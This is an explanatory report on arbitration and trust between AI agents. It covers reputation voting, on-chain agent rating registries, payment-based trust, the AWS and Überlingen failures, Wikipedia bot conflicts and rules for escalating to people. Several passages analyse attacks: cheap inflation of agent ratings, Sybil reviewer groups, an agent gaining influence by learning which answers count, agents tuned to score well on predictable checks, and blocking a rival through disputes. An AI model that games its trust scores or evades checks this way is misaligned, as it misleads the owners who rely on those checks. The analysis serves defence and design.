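Johnson tested the voting weights described earlier on 100 simulated agents that followed simple rules instead of using language models. They voted on 1,000 pieces of knowledge, half of which were good. In the milder scenario, 40% of the agents were honest, 10% were malicious and 5% built up trust before exploiting it. The others were lazy, faulty, selectively dishonest or inclined to copy the voter with the highest reputation. In the harsher scenario, only 25% were honest. The table shows the share of accepted items that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

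| Version of the protocol | Milder scenario | Harsher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| With votes visible to other voters | 74.4% | 72.1% |

Reputation weights helped in both scenarios, and helped more when there were fewer honest agents. Hiding the votes until everyone had voted helped even more, because it stopped agents from copying whoever had the highest reputation. The size of that effect depends on the share of copiers, which Johnson set at 10% in both scenarios. The simulation had no Sybil attack, so it doesn't test the weakness Johnson describes to attackers who can easily create many identities.

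Johnson then replayed 202,315 real ratings from Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X rate corrections to posts. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the weighted protocol matched the platform's final decision 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a simple majority. On notes with more than 200 ratings, it did worse than the majority, at 95.0% against 98.2%. These gaps amount to about three and seven notes, so neither is strong evidence. Weighting would plausibly help most when there are few opinions, as is usual for an arbiter.

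### A public registry of agent ratings

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It is meant to help agents from different organisations decide whether to deal with each other. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's registered owner or operator can rate it. The first registry opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

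Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. By then the three registries contained 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings. The ratings covered 34,461 agents and came from 3,767 reviewers, if each chain is counted separately. Most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

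Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before anyone can use it as a sign of trustworthiness:

- All the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A small number of dishonest ratings can't move the average to any value the attacker wants.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

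They found that the registries met none of them. The scales differ even among ratings with the same label. On Ethereum, half of the ratings labelled "review" were 4 or lower, but a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers were apparently marking out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent with 5 out of 5 from one reviewer and 60 out of 100 from another would average 32.5. On Base, 730 entries recorded an agent's revenue instead of an opinion of the agent. The standard deliberately allows this so that developers can record whatever they find useful.

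Evidence of real interactions was also rare. Depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents in this market typically use. The registry doesn't check the proofs reviewers attach. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged ratings with a proof as suspicious just as often as ratings without one.

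### How many ratings it takes to move a score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a known mean, and somebody wants to raise that mean to a target by adding ratings at the maximum. The number needed is

k = n × (target − mean) / (maximum − target), rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 needs 20 × (90 − 80)/(100 − 90) = 20 more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Each new rating is 10 points above the target and offsets one old rating, which is on average 10 points below it.

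Few agents have 20 ratings. The average rated agent had 2.0 on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base. Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to ratings that appeared to use a 0–100 scale and found that one extra top rating would bring the median agent's score to 90 on every chain. A reviewer pays only the transaction fee, so the median cost of reaching 90 was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Twenty ratings would cost about $1.10 on Ethereum and $0.05 on Base.

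The gain can be much larger than the cost of moving a score. Among agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times that cost. That still isn't much money, and the study doesn't establish that anyone lost money because of a manipulated rating.

The formula also assumes that no rating can exceed 100, but the registry has practically no maximum or minimum. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one extreme enough rating could reduce that average to zero.

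A median removes this last problem, because a single extreme value counts no more than any other high or low rating. Its advantage against ordinary top ratings depends on the target score. The table shows how many ratings of 100 an agent with 20 ratings of exactly 80 needs to reach different targets.

| Target | Using the mean | Using the median |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 7 | 20 |
| 90 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 60 | 21 |

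The median barely moves until the new ratings are about as numerous as the old ones, and then it jumps. This makes it harder to raise slightly than the mean, but easier to raise a lot. If an agent has only one rating, an 80, a new rating of 100 brings both the mean and the median to 90. A median can't replace a limit on how many ratings each reviewer may contribute, and Xiong and colleagues recommend using both. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

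### Reviewers who share a source of money

A blockchain address needs money for fees before it can rate anyone. To find Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's address to the address that first sent it money, and repeated this until the trail ended. If several reviewers' trails led to the same source, they flagged those reviewers as a possible coordinated group, even if the reviewers were active on different blockchains. They then removed all the flagged reviewers' ratings.

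| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most reviewers on Ethereum were flagged, but they wrote fewer than half of the ratings there, so most agents kept some ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, one group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total.

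A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls the addresses. A currency exchange or a company that helps people get started could be the first to send money to many unrelated users, and the method excludes only sources that are programs on the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns and don't estimate how many honest reviewers they flagged.

The method also misses some groups. On Base, a separate analysis traced 80 reviewers to one operator that had paid them through such a program. Each gave a top rating to ten agents, and all but one of the reviewers then stopped making transactions. Behaviour like this is much stronger evidence of coordination than shared funding alone.

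The flagged ratings also did not always make agents look better. For agents that still had other ratings, removing the flagged ones typically lowered the score by 11 points on Ethereum, raised it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Xiong and colleagues think much of the activity was automated seeding of ratings, which could make a registry useless without favouring any particular agent.

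The raw average in ERC-8004 was never meant to be a trust signal, which answers much of this criticism. According to Xiong and colleagues, the specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks. Anyone who requests a summary must name the reviewers to include and can restrict it to one label. Other developers are meant to build scoring systems on top of the registry.

The reply is reasonable for a buyer that already knows some reliable reviewers, since strangers' ratings then have no effect. But a buyer that knows no reviewers needs a way to choose them, and Xiong and colleagues found that the expected systems for rating reviewers did not yet exist. Restricting a summary to one label doesn't help if people use different scales under that label. A separate scoring system would also have to use the same unverified ratings unless it had better data.

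### Using payments instead of ratings

Payments are one source of better data. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 66 million payments, totaling $6.1 million, that agents made over 157 days through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments on the web.

Anduin rates providers separately for each buyer. To rate a provider that is new to a buyer, it finds other buyers who use some of the same providers as this buyer and looks at how much they have paid the new one. Their payments count only up to a limit, which depends on how much they have spent with the shared providers.

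An attacker can create fake buyers and have them pay its own provider at almost no cost, because it gets the money back. But these buyers count only if they also pay providers that the real buyer already uses, and the attacker loses that money. Ramji and colleagues prove that the fake provider's score can't exceed the amount the attacker spends on those other providers, however many identities it creates.

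In simulated attacks against 813 buyers who had spent a total of $41,331, putting a fake provider first on every buyer's list cost at least $8,259, or 20% of that spending, with the best version of Anduin. It cost $358 with a simpler rule that counts how many similar buyers use a provider. Anduin predicted which new provider a buyer would choose next about as well as the simpler rule, ranking the correct provider first for 22.8% of buyers compared with 23.2%.

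The 20% figure applies only to reaching first place on every buyer's list. Getting into every buyer's top 25 cost $554, or 1.3% of the buyers' spending. Reaching first place for just the largest buyer cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. Whether such an attack pays depends on how far down the list buyers look and how much profit the attacker makes from each buyer.

Ramji and colleagues could test the predictions only on buyers who later tried an established provider they hadn't used before, which excluded more than 99% of buyers. Buyers without a payment history get no ratings. The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider, so it doesn't cover a provider that gives good service for months and then starts to cheat, the kind of attack that defeated the warm-up scores. Payments show that customers use a provider, but they are only indirect evidence of quality.

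### Limiting the possible loss

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much buyers can lose when their trust is misplaced. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to other agents. A payment can go ahead only if a path of trust with enough unused capacity connects the buyer to the provider. The payment reserves that capacity. Good or neutral feedback releases it for later payments, while bad feedback uses it up permanently.

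Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to an attacker. The attacker can create thousands of fake (Sybil) identities that trust each other with any amount, but every payment from an honest agent still counts against one of those two $10 limits, so the honest agents can't have more than $20 at risk at any time. Zhang and colleagues report that the amount at risk stayed within the overall limit in tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities.

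Dishonest buyers could try to use up other people's capacity by leaving bad feedback, but they first have to gain some capacity themselves by paying honest providers and leaving good feedback. The system also limits path length. If a path can have at most four links, each dollar an attacker has paid can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents.

Approving a typical payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21. That is reasonable for a $50 payment, but the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. In much of the current market, the system would therefore cost far more than the payments it protects. Demand for some protection is likely to grow, though, since Zhang and colleagues report that owners had registered over 550,000 agents in blockchain markets by October 2026.

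### Scores inside one organisation

A company that runs its own arbiter can prevent many of these attacks. It decides which agents exist, so an outsider can't add hundreds of reviewers for a few dollars. It can also require every rating to refer to a change in its own logs, and define one rating scale for everyone. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence by principal instead of by address. This is difficult on a public blockchain, but a company that knows which team runs each agent could easily count ten agents from one team as a single reviewer.

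However, controlling identities doesn't make the trust score a good measure of trustworthiness. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, the group of agents was fixed, the owner set every trust weight, and the agents couldn't see their own weights. The attacker still gained more influence than it would have had without trust weights, because it knew which answers counted towards its score.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose the shop's owner checks the scheduling agent's work every Monday morning and uses the results as its trust score. A developer who wants a better score might tune the agent to do well on Monday mornings, and the score would be a poor measure of its work on Saturday nights. If the owner instead counted every change that nobody reversed as a success, the agent could earn a high score just because nobody checked its work.

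Random checks are harder to prepare for, but they work better against repeated misbehaviour than against a single serious act. If the owner checks a random 20% of changes, the chance of catching a single bad change is 20%, while the chance of catching at least one of ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The owner should therefore check every change that could do serious harm, such as deleting the customer list, even if the agent has an excellent score.

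Johnson's simulation suggests that when agents review each other's proposals, their votes should be hidden until all of them have voted. Hiding the reviewers' trust scores would probably also help, because agents inclined to follow the most trusted reviewer wouldn't know which one it is.

The owner could also apply the idea behind AgentValve and limit how many unconfirmed changes an agent may have at once. If the scheduling agent may have only one unconfirmed status change and gets it wrong, it can't make another until the owner or the sensor on the lock has checked the first, whether the agent's trust score is 0.5 or 0.99. Correct changes also have to wait, so the limit works better for changes that a sensor or program can confirm quickly than for those that only a busy owner can judge.

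## Recorded collisions between automated systems, and between machines and people

Shared resources can fail even when every actor is working toward its assigned goal, as happened in a 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services and a 2002 mid-air collision over Germany. The official accounts of both are detailed enough to show which part of the arbitration failed.

### A freshness check that went stale

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service run by the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), became unreachable in Northern Virginia for almost three hours. Other services that depend on it had problems until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to two copies of the same program that interfered with each other.

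Customers' software finds DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns network addresses. The right addresses keep changing, so a program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up a new plan. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans to a list of endpoints, the names customers use to reach the service. The copies work independently so that one can fail without stopping the others.

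Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. With invented plan numbers, this is what happened:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, finds that it is newer than plan 99 and starts work. Unusual delays force it to retry several endpoints.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans and reaches plan 150.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 150, quickly applies it to every endpoint and starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
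4. Enactor A reaches the main endpoint and replaces plan 150 with plan 100.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 100, and all the endpoint's addresses disappear with it.

Enactor A's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time of the write. The shop's scheduling agent made a similar mistake, except that it never compared versions. AWS also applied each update as a transaction, so no endpoint could end up with a mixture of two plans, but an older plan could still overwrite a newer one. Using the plan numbers as fencing tokens would have prevented that.

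The clean-up used its own age rule and treated any plan far behind the newest as safe to delete. The outdated plan alone would probably have done little harm, since some of its addresses may still have worked and a later plan would have replaced it. Deleting it left the endpoint with no addresses and prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They took 50 minutes to trace the fault to DNS and another hour and three quarters to restore all the records.

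Another time limit then slowed the recovery. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, manages its physical machines under leases that must be checked every few minutes. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 had so many leases to re-establish that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited incoming work and restarted some of the managing computers. The leases were restored about three hours after the database. A recency bound could cause the same problem after a long interruption if proposals expire faster than the arbiter can process them.

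AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said it would fix the fault and add protections against applying incorrect plans before switching them on again. Two obvious protections would be to compare plan numbers again at every write and to have the clean-up process check whether a plan is in use.

AWS's Enactors usually finish quickly, so the weakness appeared only after an unusual delay. AI agents routinely take a long time between reading and writing, so they need a check at the moment of writing even more than the Enactors did.

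### Two instructions for one crew

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger plane and a Boeing cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. They collided, and all 71 people on the two planes died.

Both planes carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by radio and first warns the crew of traffic. If a collision is close, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

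The Zurich controller responsible for both planes was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and the main telephone system was out of service for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

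| Time | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | | |
| 21:34:56 | | Crew begins to descend as TCAS says "climb" | TCAS says "descend", and the pilot obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledges it and keeps descending | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS says to descend faster |
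| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's report | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS says to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision | Collision |

The controller planned for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Either plan would have worked if both crews had followed it, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both planes descended and collided at 34,890 feet, about 1,100 feet below where they had started. If either had stayed level, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart, slightly more than the 1,000 feet the rules required.

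The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised, because it didn't transmit its advisories to the ground and crews had to report them by radio. The Boeing's copilot had just left his seat and the frequency was busy, so the crew's report came 23 seconds after the advisory. TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction either. It can reverse its advice if a crew goes the wrong way, but to prevent frequent reversals, it does so only once the planes are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both planes were descending at nearly the same height, so the conditions for a reversal were never met.

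In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on that flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. The controller's instruction came seven seconds before the TCAS one, and that lead seems to have determined which one the crew followed.

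### When the machine outranks the person

The crew could have found support for either choice in the documents in force:

- The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air travel, left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a traffic conflict.
- A mainly technical ICAO annex warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory.
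- The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow an advisory that contradicted the controller.
- The Tupolev's manual described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS.

The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident. The Boeing operator had based its training on a clearer circular from the United States.

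There had been earlier warnings. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), a safety notice from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, describes another flight on which a controller's instruction was the opposite of the onboard system's, and urges all crews to follow the system. Eurocontrol was still preparing the bulletin when the planes collided. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012), a page on a pilot's personal website, describes a near miss over Japan in January 2001, in which a trainee controller contradicted TCAS and two airliners with 677 people on board almost hit each other.

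In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory unless obeying it would be too dangerous, even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after the advisory. ICAO's procedures now give TCAS this priority.

The BFU argues that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS does, and that checking with the controller could use up the time needed to avoid a collision. Coordination between the planes seems at least as important, because TCAS issues each advisory on the assumption that the other crew will do the opposite. A crew that overrides its advisory therefore also undermines the other plane's manoeuvre.

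That is also a reason not to let each crew decide whether to follow TCAS based on its own trust in the system. The Tupolev's pilots had never practised with TCAS in a simulator, had flown few routes that required it and had never responded to a real advisory. Given only that experience, relying on the controller may have been reasonable. The Boeing's crew trained with TCAS regularly and obeyed it within seconds. The two crews followed different instructions, much as database copies with different trust scores can resolve the same conflict differently. A fixed ranking of TCAS and the controller would have given both crews the same answer about which to follow.

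TCAS outranks the controller only on climbing and descending, and only from the time it issues an advisory until it announces that the planes are clear of each other. The crew then goes back to the controller's instructions. The Tupolev's manual also ranked warnings about hitting the ground above TCAS. A written policy with conditions can express this ranking, but a single authority score per role, like the one in He and Yu's formula, can't, because the controller ranks above TCAS at one moment and below it the next.

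The AWS outage included a case where people were right to overrule the machine. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so working equipment repeatedly failed the checks, dropped out of service and came back. More than two and a half hours after monitoring first detected the problem, engineers switched off part of the automatic response, which returned the healthy equipment to service and ended the connection errors. The engineers had time to find out that the equipment was healthy, while the crews over Überlingen had 36 seconds from the first advisory to the collision. It makes sense for rank to depend on who can get the better information in the time available. AWS is also adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer, a device that spreads traffic over many servers, can remove after failed checks, which reduces the damage from a wrong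 decision by a person or a machine.

### Wikipedia bots that undo each other

Wikipedia's bots are programs that make routine edits, such as repairing links. Wikipedia does not rank their edits as they arrive. Any bot can revert another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page, and the latest version stands until a bot or a person changes it.

In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted reverts in 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English edition, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted other people an average of 3 times. Some exchanges lasted years. Tsvetkova and colleagues attributed the disagreements to bot owners having no formal way to coordinate.

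Bots make far more edits than people, which makes the comparison between them less dramatic than it looks. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. Most of the conflict involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikipedia moved those links to a central database in 2013, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict had since ended.

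Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, questioned whether most reverts between Wikipedia bots were conflicts. Their first example is Addbot, which undid 146,614 edits by other bots in March 2013. It was deleting old links between language editions after the links had moved to a central database, and the communities concerned had approved the deletions.

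In another example, editors disagreed about the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations". Each time someone renamed the article, older addresses redirected to a page that was itself only a redirect, and a bot fixed them. When an editor changed the title back, a second bot's fix restored the earlier version of the redirects, which counted as a revert of the first bot. Both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, so any conflict was between the people choosing the title.

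Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2016, including 561,936 on articles. They read samples, identified types of work from the bots' edit notes, and classified the rest in bulk. On articles, 95.8% of the reverts were repairs to redirects and language links. The reverted bot never responded in 93.9% of cases, and the median time before a revert was 62 days. They estimated that about 0.5% of the article reverts, and at most 4%, were genuine conflicts.

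Both researchers had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, and their classification depends on their judgment of what counts as routine. But they published their code and samples, and the long delays and missing replies are hard to reconcile with constant fighting. In a smaller student project from 2021, *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane also looked at edits in context. They studied four bots and found some malfunctions but no conflict.

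The real conflicts had various causes. FrescoBot shortened links that Mathbot had written in a longer form, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the longer form. This went on for two and a half years, although the developers had no basic disagreement. In another case, an administrator gave one bot a new category name but forgot to update the page that another bot followed, so the two bots kept moving articles back and forth between the old and new categories. Correcting the page ended the conflict.

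In July 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II reverted each other 41 times in four days on a single article, and 396 times in all. CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to dead references, but a bug made it delete part of each reference instead. Its edit notes still read "Rescuing 1 sources", so an arbiter that relied on an actor's own description of a change would have classed these edits as repairs.

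In one dispute on Wikipedia, bots had incompatible goals. Mathbot's lists included links that Wikipedia's guidelines discourage, because the mathematics editors found them useful, and other bots kept changing those links to follow the guidelines. The editors argued for two months and wrote 17,500 words before agreeing that the public lists would follow the guidelines and Mathbot would keep a separate set for the mathematicians. Ranking the bots would have ended the reverts on the first day, but either the mathematicians would have lost their links or the public lists would have kept links that the guidelines discourage.

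### Approval beforehand and repair afterwards

Wikipedia does have arbiters, but they are people who act before a bot starts or after something goes wrong. Geiger and Halfaker describe the English edition's rules as they stood in 2017:

- A bot may not edit articles until a committee, the Bot Approvals Group, has approved it for a specific, well-defined task.
- Any editor can raise a concern with the bot's operator. An operator who doesn't respond adequately can lose the approval.
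- Any of about 1,250 administrators can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task.
- Highly controversial cases can go to the Arbitration Committee, which also settles disputes between editors.

These rules weaken but don't refute Tsvetkova and colleagues' point about the lack of formal coordination. The committee reviews one task at a time and can't foresee how every pair of bots will interact. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II, for example, both had approval. Geiger and Halfaker report that in every genuine conflict they examined, Wikipedians had already found and solved the problem, which suggests that the repair stage works well. But they started from the edit logs and acknowledge that they probably missed some conflicts.

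The system can work slowly because Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its pages and most of the disputed edits did little damage. For example, links stayed in the wrong format for two and a half years without much harm to anyone. The rules also make a person responsible for every bot, which would be useful for AI agents too. Agents that edit documents could probably work under similar rules, with a quick way to block them, but for agents that send payments, an administrator's block would come too late.

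### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

These investigations explain how the failures happened, but not how often similar ones do. AWS lists seven post-event summaries from August 2019 to October 2025, covering many kinds of failure. If an old plan had replaced a new one at another time, but the next plan had corrected it before any clean-up ran, customers would probably have noticed nothing and AWS would have had little reason to publish a report.

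Law and Albright describe aviation near misses in which crews received contradictory instructions, so Überlingen wasn't unique. But to estimate the risk, an investigator would also need to count the times crews received such instructions and passed each other safely.

Wikipedia allows a rough estimate of how often bots conflict because it logs ordinary edits along with disputed ones. Depending on the language, 0.5% to 1% of bots' edits to articles reverted another bot. If about 0.5% of those reverts were real conflicts, as Geiger and Halfaker estimate, roughly one in every 20,000 to 40,000 bot edits was a conflict. The figure applies to bots with fixed code, a narrow task and prior approval, so it is a poor guide to AI agents that choose their own steps. It also counts only edits that restored an earlier version exactly, so it misses cases where a bot overwrote another's work while adding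 something new.

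## Escalation to people: rules, delays and reviewers

A system that passes conflicts to people needs rules for what happens before they answer. Wikipedia's editors could argue for two months about Mathbot's links because the pages stayed usable in the meantime, but a decision about a payment or a shop's opening status often can't wait that long.

### What an escalation rule must specify

An escalation rule has five parts:

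- the trigger, such as a near-tie in the scores or an irreversible action
- the person who decides
- the information that person sees
- the state of the resource in the meantime
- the outcome if nobody answers

In the SARC paper, Besanson gives the example of an agent that buys supplies. If the agent proposes an order of €50,000 or more, the system holds it and sends it to a group of procurement managers, who have 600 seconds to approve, deny or modify it. If nobody answers, the system denies the order. If a manager modifies the order, it goes through the automatic checks again, because the manager's version could also break a rule.

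Besanson bases the deadline on how long the company could still undo the action cheaply. For an order the system is holding back, it seems more useful to base the deadline on how long the order can wait before it loses its value.

A reviewer may need more choices than yes and no. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds options such as reducing an agent's permissions, deferring the action until some condition holds, and rolling back a change that has taken effect. A shop owner who is unsure about a burst pipe could defer "closed" until someone has checked the door.

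Someone also has to maintain the rule. AWS's customer guidance page *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems* recommends storing the policies outside the arbiter's code so that people can correct a bad one quickly. It also recommends tracking how often conflicts reach a person and which pairs of agents cause most of them, since redesigning how those agents coordinate would help most.

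### The page while the question is open

Suppose the shop's page says "open" on Monday. One owner's agent proposes "closed" for stocktaking, the other owner objects, and they can't discuss it until lunch. The system could do any of the following until then:

| Rule | What the page shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current state | "Open", but people can still make new changes | Favours whoever wrote first |
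| Freeze the status | "Open", and nobody can change it | Blocks correct updates too |
| Use a safe default | A value chosen beforehand, such as "please call" | Anyone who likes the default can start a dispute to get it |

The first two rules look the same to customers until something else changes. If the owner in the shop falls ill at 11:00 and locks up, the rule that keeps the current state still allows a new entry of "closed". Under a freeze, the page keeps showing "open" until someone settles the original dispute. If the freeze covers the whole record, the hours agent can't correct the holiday hours either.

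A freeze makes more sense if further changes would make the dispute harder to resolve, for example when two agents keep rewriting the same file. A safe default works well if one value does little harm whoever is right, though many resources have no such value. A shop's listing has one in "please call", which only makes customers phone, whereas a wrong "open" sends them to a locked door and a wrong "closed" loses sales.

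Besanson recommends denying the action if nobody answers in time. Approving it instead would remove human oversight whenever the reviewers are overloaded. But denial is safe only if doing nothing is safe. An agent trying to shut off the water to a burst pipe shouldn't have to wait ten minutes and then get a refusal. The outcome after a timeout should therefore depend on the action.

### How MPAC handles a dispute

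MPAC, the protocol that Qian and colleagues designed for agents with different principals, covers most of these parts. A dispute goes through the following steps:

1. Each agent declares an intent before it acts. The intent states the goal, the resources the agent will touch and how long the declaration lasts. The stricter version of the protocol requires this, and the basic version recommends it.
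2. A coordinating program compares the intents. If two overlap, it sends the participants a conflict report with a category and a severity.
3. Each participant replies that it has seen the report, accepts it or disputes it.
4. An owner or arbiter can resolve the conflict. If a participant escalates it to a named person or agent, only that target or an arbiter can then resolve it.
5. If no resolution arrives by the deadline, the coordinator freezes the contested resources and rejects any change to them.

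The coordinator rejects resolutions from anyone without the right role, and an agent can't become an arbiter by declaring itself one. The PyPI page for *mpac-protocol*, the reference software, lists a default deadline of 300 seconds and describes the project as experimental.

In one demonstration, an agent planned to fix a security fault in two files while another planned to reorganise the same files. Both agents were language models, and each independently gave the security fix priority. In another demonstration, two agents continued to disagree, and an arbiter, also a language model, decided. The demonstrations show that the protocol can bring a dispute to a decision, but they provide little evidence of how people would handle one.

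Qian and colleagues also timed three agents reviewing a set of related code changes. The review took 131.76 seconds when the agents worked one after another with human mediation and 27.38 seconds with MPAC, which is 4.8 times as fast. They ran each version only once and present the result as evidence that a large saving is possible, not as an estimate of the typical saving.

The comparison also changed two things at once, since the MPAC version both added the protocol and let the agents work in parallel. In the serial version, waiting and rework took 68.65 seconds and the agents' own decisions took 63.11. Without any waiting or rework, three agents working in turn would still have needed about 63 seconds. The rest of the gain came from working in parallel. A third version, with parallel agents and no protocol, would have shown how much MPAC itself contributed.

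### Blocking a rival by disputing

Freezing can reward a participant that wants nothing to change. Suppose a shopping centre wants its agent to put new holiday hours on a page, and a delivery company wants to keep the old ones. The delivery company's agent declares an overlapping intent, disputes the conflict report and waits. If nobody with authority decides within five minutes, the coordinator freezes the hours and the old ones stay. The delivery company loses nothing from the freeze because it never wanted to change the hours.

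MPAC limits this tactic to some extent. The coordinator dismisses a conflict once all the intents and changes behind it have ended, and it can eventually force a frozen conflict to close. It rejects new intents that fall entirely within the frozen area but accepts ones that overlap it only partly. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly dealt with participants who lie or try to evade the rules.

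A freeze can also favour whoever acted first. By default, agents using the software make changes before reporting them, so a disputed change may already be in place when the freeze begins, and the freeze keeps it there.

Repeated disputes could block the page for a long time even if each freeze is short. If an arbiter needs an hour to settle each dispute, eight in a row would block the page for an eight-hour trading day. The participants could limit each principal's open disputes, freeze only the disputed field, or require a deposit that a principal loses after a baseless dispute. A deposit would also discourage some honest objections.

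### When a conflict is worth a person's time

Let p be the chance that the arbiter's preferred proposal is the wrong one. If the person would always decide correctly, the system should escalate when

p × cost of a wrong winner > cost of deferral

The loss from deferral includes the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. If a wrong winner causes a loss of 100 and deferral causes a loss of 2, the system should escalate whenever p, the probability that the arbiter's choice is wrong, is above 2%. If a wrong winner causes a loss of only 4, the threshold is 50%. Escalation is then never worthwhile in a conflict between two proposals, because the arbiter can choose the one more likely to be right, which keeps p at or below 50%.

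Engineers worked out the classical "reject option" in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. Under this rule, a machine should decline to classify a character if the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of having a person read it.

The threshold also determines how wide a tie band should be, provided that somebody has measured how often the higher-scoring proposal turns out to be wrong. Suppose the records fit the curve

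p = 1 / (1 + e^(20 × difference in scores))

The chance of error is then 50% when the scores are equal, 27% when they differ by 0.05, and 12% when they differ by 0.10. It falls to 2% only when they differ by about 0.195, so with costs of 100 and 2, a tie band of 0.05 would be far too narrow.

Real reviewers make mistakes, though. If a reviewer chooses the wrong proposal with probability q, escalation is worthwhile only when

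p > q + cost of deferral / cost of a wrong winner

If the reviewer is wrong 25% of the time, the threshold rises from 2% to 27%, and the correct tie band shrinks from about 0.195 to about 0.05. A designer who assumes perfect reviewers will therefore escalate many conflicts that the arbiter would have decided better alone.

No single band suits every change, because deleting a customer list does far more harm than showing the wrong hours. Calculating the threshold separately for each kind of change would be better. Widening the band everywhere would also let the order of arrival affect more outcomes.

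### Reviewers and queues

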